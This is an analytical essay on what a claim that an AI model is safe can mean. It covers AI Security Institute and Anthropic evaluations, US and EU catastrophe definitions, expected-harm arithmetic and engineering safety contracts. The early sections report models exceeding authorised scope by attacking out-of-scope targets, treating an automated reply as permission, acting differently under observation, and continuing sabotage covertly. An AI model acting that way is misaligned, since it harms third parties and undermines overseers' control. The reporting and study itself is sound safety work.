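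On 28 September 2026, AISI published a propensity claim that comes much closer to specifying the situation it applies to. AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that couldn't affect live systems, with the model's filters against hacking switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack (one that plants malicious code in software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

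The 29.2% rate depends on the test conditions. Astra worked from a summary of earlier failed attempts, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports. It often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI reworded the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

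The figures also mix propensity with capability, since a model can complete an attack only if it attempts one and has the skill to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much weaker hacker than GPT-6 Astra. In a later AISI test on a simulated company network, Sol failed every time, while Astra succeeded in every run it finished, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Part of the gap between 6.3% and 29.2% may therefore reflect skill. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, in addition to completing more attacks.

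OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order to AISI's. In OpenAI's test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, as quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. Which model seems better behaved therefore depends on which test someone has seen.

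AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. A model that detects a simulation may behave better because it is being watched, or worse because nothing real is at stake. Astra sometimes justified its actions by claiming that the attack wasn't dangerous, which was true in the simulation. AISI therefore concluded only that it was "possible" that the model would attempt the same actions outside a simulation.

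### Propensity combined with access

How much harm a model's propensity leads to depends on what the model can access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses this for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily in its own work and offered to a limited group of customers in April. It considers the threat that a model with access inside an organisation tampers with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. This threat excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, so no user needs to intend harm.

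Anthropic reasons that this kind of harm requires the model to attempt a harmful action and succeed, and it assesses the two separately. It estimates the likelihood of an attempt from audits, training records and the model's behaviour in internal use, and the likelihood of success from monitoring, security and the model's ability to act covertly. It then applies both judgments to six ways harm could occur, such as the model deliberately doing safety research badly or planting flaws in code to help later models.

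Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls. But it had the opportunity to perform most of the actions on the list, so Anthropic couldn't rely on limited access to rule any of them out. The company had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not believe it had coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", while calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far.

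A new model can be less likely to attempt harm on any given task and still make more harmful attempts overall. If it attempts something harmful half as often per task, but people trust it with ten times as many tasks, it will make five times as many attempts. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that clients choose to climb, whereas the public is more like passengers on a plane with AI as its engine. Their objection is about who consents to the risk and doesn't change the arithmetic.

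Verma and Tkeshelashvili also cite AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. The model didn't begin sabotage on its own, so a developer that tested only for spontaneous sabotage would have found none. But when AISI gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, usually covertly.

Assessing attempts and success separately can also go wrong if the same situations make both more likely. Suppose a model misbehaves in one situation in a hundred and safeguards are weak in one situation in a hundred. The two coincide in one situation in 10,000 if they are unrelated, but in one in a hundred if they are the same situations. Anthropic recognised that some contexts might both bring out rare misaligned actions and offer good opportunities for them, and expected this to be rare but possible. Three months later, OpenAI's tests combined impossible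 tasks and very long runs, which encouraged misconduct, with missing filters and monitoring, which made it easier for that misconduct to cause harm.

### A verdict before release

In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico linked the decision to the worry that existing safeguards might not be enough for models more capable than the one AISI had tested.

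OpenAI could decide before finding out what customers would build, because the verdict hardly depended on it. An agent that exceeds its authority is a problem whether it repairs code, manages a hospital's records or books flights.

The decision still applied to a specific context, a public release with the safeguards OpenAI had at the time. OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Since both the model and the safeguards had changed, the release alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had reduced the propensity or only contained it better.

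## Claims limited to catastrophic outcomes

OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6.1 Astra hardly depended on who its customers would be. Similarly, a common reply to the context argument is that some outcomes are harmful whoever causes them, such as sixty deaths in a nerve agent attack. So if "this model is safe" means only that the model won't help cause a catastrophe, the claim may be definite even though nobody can list everything people will do with the model.

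American legislators have mostly followed this approach, and the EU has partly followed it. Their definitions differ enough to change the verdict on the same model.

### How the laws define a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, was about "critical harm". In the version that lawmakers passed, this included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which left the list open, and the bill didn't define "mass casualties".

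California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

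- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk depends on both the size of the harm and the model's conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead summarises it as a list of four alternatives, made up of the deaths and damage and three kinds of conduct. On that reading, any expert-level help with a weapon would be a catastrophic risk, even if the weapon couldn't hurt more than one person.

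New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. An amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this with California's definition almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the amendment and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. AI is equally dangerous whichever number the law uses, so New York seems to have lowered its figure from 100 to 50 to match California.

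The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines "systemic risk" without giving a figure. It is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". What counts as most advanced changes every few months, so the definition's scope changes too.

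Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. Bengio was among the chairs of the expert groups behind the Code's safety chapter. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the chapter's examples include risks to mental health, privacy and the environment, so the EU's law is not limited to the catastrophes it names.

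| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm that counts | "Mass casualties", or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | No figure |
| Several smaller attacks | A series of cyberattacks can count together | The harm must come from a single incident | The risk must be able to spread at scale |
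| The model's share | The model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | The developer's activities "materially contribute" | For weapons and hacking, significantly lower barriers or greater impact |
| Tolerable probability | No "unreasonable risk" | Not stated | The developer sets and justifies its own criteria |
| Help that is already public | Excluded | Excluded if available in a substantially similar form | No such exclusion in the list of risks |

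### What naming the harm settles

Naming a catastrophic harm fixes H in the formula P(H | M, C, T) ≤ t, so people no longer disagree merely because they have different harms in mind. It also makes most contexts irrelevant. A regulator who asks only about incidents that kill fifty people doesn't need to know whether the model suits thirteen-year-olds, because a tutoring app's arithmetic mistakes can't cause such an incident.

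Specifying the harm also makes the earlier inequality about capabilities more useful, because experts can then identify abilities a model would need to contribute to it. They can do this for an epidemic from an engineered pathogen, for example, but nobody can do it for a vaguely defined harm.

The California and New York laws exclude the lawful activity of the federal government, so whether they count mass death as a harm depends partly on who uses the model. If a frontier model helped the US military kill sixty people in a lawful strike, the deaths would fall outside the definition, but they could fall within it if the model had helped a terrorist. People may disagree about whether that exclusion is right, but it is easy to state, so it doesn't make the claim vague.

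Harmful manipulation is harder to define. The EU code describes it as the "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A campaign that persuades millions of smokers to quit may use the same personalised targeting as one that persuades parents to refuse a vaccine. Calling only the second a distortion requires a judgment about what the audience ought to believe. Limiting safety claims to catastrophic outcomes therefore works better for outcomes such as deaths than for those whose definition includes a judgment about who is right.

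Limiting the claim to catastrophic outcomes also makes it much weaker than "safe" ordinarily suggests, since a model that can't contribute to a catastrophe may still give bad medical advice. Evidence for the limited claim doesn't support an unqualified claim that the model is safe.

### Probability and severity

None of these laws sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk". The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill's final version would not have required developers to prove anything or prevent every harm. SB 53 applies to "foreseeable and material" risks and requires the largest developers to say how they assess them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill prescribes no particular standard for these disclosures.

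The EU code also lets developers set the standard, but it regulates how they do so. For each of the four listed risks, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The signatory must allow a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and failures of its safeguards. It can state its risk estimate as a number or a word such as "moderate". Two signatories could therefore study the same model, agree about every fact and reach different conclusions about whether its risk is acceptable.

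A single probability threshold may also not be enough, because a legal definition of catastrophe sets a minimum level of harm but no maximum. An attack that kills 51 people and a pandemic that kills 51 million both qualify, but few people would tolerate the same probability of each. If people cared only about expected deaths and would accept at most a one in a thousand yearly chance of the attack, they would accept at most a one in a billion yearly chance of the pandemic.

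Anthropic partly addresses this problem with separate thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It judged in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. That judgment is compatible with its warning about well-resourced attackers if most of the model's help concerns weapons that people already know how to make. A claim that a model is "safe for biological weapons" would leave it unclear which threshold Anthropic meant.

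The laws don't give a period either. The EU code comes closest, telling signatories who are reviewing their safety frameworks to consider how people will use their models over the next twelve months. A year is a natural choice, but developers sell models for different lengths of time, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep running it indefinitely.

### The model's share in the harm

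An attacker might use a model to translate a published paper and tidy his notes, and then kill sixty people. Another might use one to solve a problem that had delayed his attack for a year. Both models played some part, but only the second seems to have made much difference. Terms such as "materially contribute" and "materially enabled" are meant to separate such cases, but neither term defines how much help is material.

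The original version of New York's bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a standard the Future of Privacy Forum describes as narrower than SB 53's. The difference is large for rare disasters. If releasing a model carries a one in a thousand chance of a massacre, a massacre isn't a probable consequence of the release. But if one happens, the model may well have contributed to it materially.

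Measuring how much difference a model made requires comparing the world with it to some world without it. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 made this comparison explicit by covering harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version dropped those words and instead excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

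SB 53 has a similar exclusion, but the other source can't be a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model like the developer's own. So a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model would have given the same answer. Anthropic used the opposite baseline when it defended Fable 5 by comparing it with other public models.

The exclusions also differ in how they apply to a model that assembles scattered facts. Suppose every fact an attacker needs is in some public paper, but nobody has put them together. Under SB 1047, a developer could argue that the model's answer was already public because an ordinary person could have found each fact. That argument would be weaker under SB 53, which requires the public version to be in a "substantially similar form".

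The EU code lets a developer avoid some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur. Small increases in capability are acceptable if they don't materially increase the risk.

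The code partly prevents the gradual rise in risk that such comparisons can allow. A reference model must either have been on the market before the safety chapter came out in 2025 or have completed the full assessment. A model that used the shortcut to skip part of the assessment therefore can't become the reference for a stronger one.

### Questions that look like ordinary biology

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that most of what a would-be bioterrorist asks a model is general biology. A critic can use this point against the idea of naming a harm. Suppose a student and an attacker ask the same question about growing bacteria and get the same answer. The answer will almost certainly not lead to mass deaths if the student receives it, but it might if the attacker does. Everyone agrees that mass death is a harm, but its probability still depends on who is asking, so limiting the claim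 to catastrophic outcomes seems to move the context from the harm (H) to its probability (P) without removing it.

This objection holds for individual conversations, because no one can calculate the chance that an answer will lead to deaths without knowing something about the reader.

But a claim about a model doesn't have to be about one conversation. It can cover all the model's users at once. The expected number of additional catastrophes in a period is

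E = a₁q₁ − a₀q₀

Here a₁ is the number of people who try to cause the catastrophe while the model is available, and q₁ is the average chance that such a person succeeds. The second term is the same calculation for a world without the model. The model is safe for this harm when E ≤ t, where t is the largest expected number of additional catastrophes that people will tolerate. An E of 0.01 a year means one extra catastrophe per century on average, if conditions stay the same.

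Students who ask about bacteria don't affect the calculation, however many there are, because they aren't trying to hurt anyone. The calculation depends on how many users are attackers and how much the model helps them, so nobody has to know which users they are. Similarly, an insurer can estimate fairly well how many of its customers will crash their cars this year without knowing which ones.

The students do matter when somebody tries to reduce E, because a filter that can't distinguish them from the attackers has to refuse both groups or help both. Such a filter can reduce E only by refusing the students too, but E is still defined.

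The formula covers only deliberate attacks, but loss of control and some cyberattacks can start with the model itself, as happened at Hugging Face. For these risks, one can replace the number of attackers with the number of tasks people give the model, and the chance that an attacker succeeds with the chance that a task leads to a catastrophe. The result can be added to the total for deliberate attacks.

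The context argument still partly applies to claims limited to catastrophes, because the number of attackers isn't a fact about the model. If a developer supplies a model only to vetted customers, a₁ may be close to zero, whereas anyone can get an open-weight copy of the same model. The EU code accordingly lists the number of users, and the "number, capacity, and motivation" of malicious actors, among the possible sources of risk. But the context now consists of a few quantities, and disagreements about them are factual, even if the facts are hard to find out.

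Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument about biological weapons depends on these quantities. They thought a lack of information wasn't what held attackers back. If so, q₁ is hardly higher than q₀ and the model adds very little danger. This is a claim that the model is safe in the limited sense, so it can be true only if that sense has a definite meaning.

### A biological example

Suppose that 200 people a year seriously try to release a pathogen that would kill more than 50 people, and that this number is the same with or without AI. Without the model, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. People will tolerate the model adding an expected 0.001 successful attacks a year. All of these figures are invented.

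| | Chance of success with the model | Expected attacks a year by people using the model | Expected attacks a year that the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Stronger model | 10 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

The stronger model fails whichever column the regulator uses. The weaker model passes if the regulator counts only the attacks that wouldn't have happened without it. But if all the attackers use the model and its help counts as a material contribution to every successful attack, the expected number is 0.0022 and the model fails, even though nearly all of those attacks would have happened anyway. A claim that specifies the harm, the threshold and the period is therefore still ambiguous unless it also specifies how to count the model's share.

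If the requests in this example all looked like ordinary biology, the developer would find it harder to stop the attackers, but the figures in the table would stay the same.

The number of attackers matters more for some models than for others. A model that doesn't improve anyone's chance of success or lead more people to try adds no risk, however many attackers there are. A model that raised the chance of success by one percentage point would exceed the threshold with a single attacker. The stronger model in the table adds a risk of 9 in 100,000 per attempt, so it stays within the threshold if no more than 11 people a year try to carry out such an attack. Whether a model like this is safe has a definite answer only once someone says how many attackers to expect.

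A model might also increase the number of attackers, because people may attempt something they would previously have thought hopeless. If the stronger model raised the number of attackers from 200 to 300, the expected number of attacks with the model would rise from 0.02 to 0.03, and the portion added by the model would rise from 0.018 to 0.028. Testing how much the model helps a typical attacker would not measure this increase.

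### A cyber example

Suppose a gang uses a model to help shut down a regional power grid, and sixty people die. The laws classify this outcome differently. SB 1047 would have covered the attack if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it, and if sixty deaths count as "mass casualties". SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. If the gang directed the model at each step, and the model never evaded anyone's control, the attack would fall outside the definition, even though the death toll exceeds the required fifty. The EU code covers the attack if it was large and sophisticated and the model made it significantly easier.

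Suppose the gang uses the same model for 400 separate break-ins at power companies, each causing $5 million of damage. The total is $2 billion, twice the amount in SB 53, but no single incident comes near that amount. SB 1047 would have counted a series of attacks together. So a developer could truthfully say that its model was safe with respect to "catastrophic cyberattacks" under SB 53's definition, even though it was unsafe under SB 1047's.

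As in biology, an attacker's requests can look like legitimate work. The total covers both attackers and defenders, but here honest users affect it. Defenders who use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them reduce the expected number of successful attacks. The EU code lists the balance between offence and defence as a source of risk for this reason.

Suppose that without the model, people would expect 0.05 catastrophic cyberattacks in the next year, or one every twenty years. The model helps attackers but helps defenders more, so the expected number falls to 0.04. Attackers still use the model in most of the remaining attacks, and some of those would have failed without it. A regulator who asks whether the model increases the expected number of catastrophes will call it safe, but one who asks whether it will materially contribute to any of them may not.

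The answer can also depend on the period. Attackers can use a new model immediately, whereas a power company may need months to test and install repairs. In the first three months, the expected number of catastrophes might be 0.02 with the model and 0.0125 without it. Over the other nine months, it might be 0.02 with the model and 0.0375 without it. The model would then reduce the expected number over the year from 0.05 to 0.04, but the yearly figure alone would not show the increase in the first three months.

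A developer could reduce the early danger by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. In the example, attackers would get little help from the model during those three months, so it might be beneficial in both periods. This would hold only as long as the developer kept attackers out and nobody stole the weights.

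## Claims about a model with stated assumptions of use

The benefit of giving defenders a model first depends on conditions that aren't facts about the model, such as the security of its weights. A developer can attach such conditions to its claim, as engineers routinely do for parts they sell without knowing where buyers will put them. Some people therefore reply to the context argument that a developer could certify a model in the same way, by stating assumptions of use. These are the conditions that the deployment context must meet for the claim to apply.

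### Parts without a car

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, engineers normally start from a vehicle. They define a function such as braking, list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, grade each hazard, and derive requirements for every part involved. Higher grades require stronger evidence.

A company that makes a chip for many different cars has no vehicle to start from, so the standard lets it develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The chip maker Renesas says that it develops most of its safety products this way. The procedure has five steps:

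1. The supplier assumes the information that a carmaker would normally provide, such as the safety goals, the design of the surrounding system and the operating conditions.
2. It derives safety requirements for the part from these assumptions.
3. It builds the part and gathers evidence that the part meets the requirements.
4. It hands over the part, the evidence and the list of assumptions.
5. Whoever builds the part into a car compares the assumed requirements with the real ones and checks that each assumption holds. If one doesn't, they analyse the consequences and then change the part, replace it or redesign the system around it.

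*Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), an article by the testing company Intertek, gives timing constraints and the assumed hazard grade as examples of what a supplier might list.

A supplier can't use this procedure for a complete function such as braking, because that function exists only in a vehicle. The standard is therefore consistent with Leveson's principle that safety is a property of whole systems, but it still lets a supplier prove something about a part.

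### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists express such a claim as a contract, which pairs an assumption A about the environment with a guarantee G about the component. A component M satisfies the contract if

for every environment E that satisfies A, M satisfies G in E.

If G is the earlier formula for safety, the claim becomes that P(H | M, C, T) ≤ t for every context C that satisfies A. This is true or false of a model before anyone chooses a deployment, because it covers every deployment that satisfies A. It doesn't cover other deployments, where the model may behave well or terribly.

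A defender of the context argument could reply that "safe if A" isn't the same as "safe". That is correct, but it supports only the moderate version of the argument, that "safe model" is an incomplete description, and the contract completes that description.

*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes a real software controller for wheel loaders, which are construction vehicles with a bucket on a lifting arm. When the driver presses a button, the controller moves the arm to a preset position, using a sensor that measures the arm's angle. The researchers developed the controller without a particular loader in mind, then built it into two loaders.

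One of the controller's contracts assumes that the sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the hydraulics deviate by at most 0.01 radians, and the stored target position is correct. If these assumptions hold and the controller's own commands are accurate to 0.01 radians, the arm will stop within 0.04 radians (about two degrees) of the target, which is the sum of the maximum sensor, hydraulic and command errors.

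The sensor also has a contract, which guarantees what the controller's contract assumes. An engineer can therefore join the two components without testing the controller's accuracy again. If somebody later fits a cheaper sensor, accurate only to 0.05 radians, the total error could reach 0.07 radians. The controller's guarantee would then no longer apply, even though the controller is unchanged and its contract is still true.

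The smaller loader does precise work, often in public places, so its designers fitted a better sensor and added a check against corruption of the stored position. The giant loader works on closed construction sites and doesn't need precision. Its components didn't meet the assumptions, but its engineers decided that an inaccurate stop wasn't a hazard there and dropped the requirement.

Some of the controller's contracts had to hold in both loaders. For example, the function switches off above a set speed, and whoever installs it must set that speed to 20 km/h or less. The researchers chose 20 for the giant loader and 10 for the small one. Šljivo and colleagues call such contracts strong, and call a contract weak if it gives an extra guarantee only where extra assumptions hold.

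A model developer could make the same division. It might require every customer to leave the developer's filters on, and separately guarantee a low rate of dangerous medication summaries in uses where a doctor checks each summary.

### Probabilistic contracts for agents

A language model can respond differently to the same instruction, so a guarantee that holds in every run is usually too much to ask. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) uses guarantees that hold with a stated probability. It treats the model as a black box and attaches these guarantees to three layers of checks around it.

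Their example is a care-home robot run by a language model. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check how the residents are, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting. The model writes a plan, which then passes through the layers:

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that forgets the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
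- The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the conditions it finds. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three guarantees hold is

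P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

where U, O and F are the guarantees of the user, operational and functional layers. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is about 0.86.

The success rate of each layer on its own is enough to calculate the minimum share of safe runs. If the three rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the layers fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of runs. In the worst case, no two layers fail in the same run, so at most 23% of runs go wrong and at least 77% are safe.

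The paper also mistakenly offers 83% as a better minimum. The formula adds back 2% for each pair of layers that fail together, so a run in which all three layers fail is no longer counted as a failure. On the paper's figures, all three fail in 0.4% of runs, so the exact probability of safety is 82.6%, below the claimed minimum. An assurance based on this formula would be too optimistic, especially when the layers tend to fail together.

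The paper's main claim is that at least three layers are needed. Its proof starts from three requirements: somebody must approve the plan before the robot acts, the check on conditions must use observations of the actual surroundings, and the check on movement must track the movement as it happens. The information for each check becomes available at a different time, so an architecture with fewer than three separately certified stages must either break a requirement or carry out the three stages inside a single component.

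The proof mostly spells out what its requirements imply, since anyone who accepts that the three checks must happen at different times has nearly accepted three stages. The requirements also suit a robot better than a coding agent, which has no arm or speed to control. The proof does support the narrower point that no check finished before deployment can establish facts that depend on where the system will be used.

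Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains. No existing method can reliably estimate the probabilities, partly because each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps. If the same language model runs several layers, a single flaw could defeat them all. When the developer updates the model, the contracts keep their structure, but the probabilities need new estimates. The framework also covers only single agents, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another through messages.

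### Ariane 5

An assumption can also stop being true without anyone noticing, as happened on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

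Part of this software aligned the system before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because engineers had wanted earlier Arianes to be able to restart the countdown quickly after a last-minute halt. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the rocket could share software with its predecessor.

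While it ran, the alignment code converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

That reasoning was right about horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The backup unit shut down, and a fraction of a second later the active unit, which had identical software, also shut down and sent out diagnostic data. The rocket's main computer treated this as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

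Stated as a contract, the assumption was that horizontal velocity would stay within Ariane 4's range while the alignment code ran, and the guarantee was that the system would keep supplying correct data. The contract was still true on Ariane 5, but it no longer applied because the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded that range.

Several groups could have noticed this. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. The specification also included no operating restrictions. The documents obscured the decision to leave three variables unprotected, so outside reviewers were unlikely to find it. The project had planned to use the real units in its simulations of the whole flight but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the units were supposed to have already passed their own tests. According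 to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, simulations with the real units could have revealed the fault.

The Board recommended that reviewers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It thought every mission-critical device should be required to have a statement of these restrictions.

The new trajectory was only one cause of the failure. The Board also blamed errors in specification and design, and criticised a rule that shut the processor down after any software exception. The unprotected conversion was a weakness on Ariane 4 too, but that rocket never flew in a way that exposed it. A supplier that states its assumptions therefore still has good reason to fix known weaknesses, in case a customer misses one of the assumptions. The Board wanted engineers to assume software is faulty until it is shown to be correct, rather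 than the reverse. Bengio and Hinton's group later took a similar position on powerful AI.

### When a part has too many uses

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, report in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that, in their experience, the car industry's method of analysing a part out of context is difficult, because the analyst has to consider every way people might use the part.

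McDermid and colleagues discuss a flat electric motor for cars that one of them advised on. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel. It might also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one for each wheel. The effect of a fault can depend on the layout. A motor that cuts out may only slow the car if it drives the whole rear axle, but it may pull the car to one side if it drives a single wheel. McDermid and colleagues conclude that handling this variety is more complex than analysing one actual design.

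Their other example is a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it has to touch frail people who may move unpredictably, so the designers would concentrate on limiting its force and making its control software reliable. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance.

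Analysing every possible use of a general-purpose model would be much harder than analysing a motor with four layouts, but the developer has to consider only the uses that its assumptions allow, and it chooses the assumptions. If it assumes very little, its claim covers nearly all of its customers but is hard to prove. If it assumes that a doctor checks every output, the claim is easier to prove but doesn't cover a company that sells a coding agent.

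Claims about dangerous capabilities are good candidates for this kind of certification because they vary much less between products than claims about everyday errors. The advice to analyse the actual design is hard to improve on for everyday errors.

Two further differences between models and car parts weaken the analogy. First, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, whereas a model that helps a criminal write a convincing email may be working as its developer intended. Carmakers have a separate standard for systems that cause harm while working as designed, and McDermid and colleagues think work on general-purpose models has more in common with that standard. Second, Ariane 5's trajectory broke an assumption by accident, whereas an attacker will look for an assumption he can break. If a claim depends on a filter, attackers will search for cases in which the filter fails.

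The York engineers want to keep studying models in isolation. They compare testing a model to analysing a car part out of context, and they hope the results can feed into the analysis of particular products. For example, if testers find that a model makes more mistakes when its surroundings differ from its training data, a company using it in a self-driving car could ask what would change between France and Germany. The road signs might differ, or the same signs might be a different size, so the car would recognise them at a different distance.

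They also note that traditional engineers often aim for one dangerous failure or fewer in a million operations, while attempts to get past a model's safeguards may succeed tens of percent of the time. Whether that gap is alarming depends on the context of use. If 20% of attacks get past the model's safeguards, the whole system can still meet the one-in-a-million target, provided that its other layers stop all but five in a million of those attacks.

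### Who checks the assumptions

In the car industry, whoever builds a part into a car checks that the part's assumptions of use hold. This makes sense because a carmaker knows its own design and is responsible for the car. But *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes difficulties in applying this method across a chain of carmaker, supplier and chip maker. AI products can have similar chains, for example when a developer licenses a model to a company that builds it into a medication tool used by a hospital.

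Who can check an assumption about a general-purpose model depends on the assumption and on how the developer released the model:

| Assumption | Model behind an interface | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| The filters are on | The developer, which runs them | Whoever runs the model, and may have removed them |
| The model is the version that the developer tested | The developer; customers may not know when it changes | Anyone, by comparing a copy with the published file |
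| A doctor checks every summary | The hospital | The hospital |
| No user is planning an attack | The developer, imperfectly, from account records | Nobody |

The customers of a hosted model are in a weaker position than a carmaker. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often depend on models that others maintain and may update outside the companies' control. A hospital that tested its medication tool in March may be running a different model in June, and the evidence from March would then no longer apply, even if the hospital had changed nothing.

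A company that uses a model with public weights can keep using the same file for as long as it likes. But public weights make misuse harder to control, because the person responsible for checking that the filters are on may be the attacker. A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't rely on filters when it makes a claim about misuse.

Such a developer can still make assumptions about what attackers can do. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' results for models trained on filtered data apply to attacks of up to 10,000 training steps. Nobody can check whether every attacker will stop there, but people can estimate what a longer attack would cost and how many attackers could afford it. This makes the assumption more like a forecast than a rule for customers.

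Regulators could check some assumptions themselves. McDermid and colleagues suggest that existing regulators handle uses in their own fields. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, would examine an AI system that plans ships' voyages. These regulators lack both the legal powers and the staff to look beyond their fields. National AI regulators would advise them and deal with direct uses of general-purpose models, such as influencing an election. They would also watch for failures that cross several fields, such as the same fault disrupting the booking systems for every form of transport at once.

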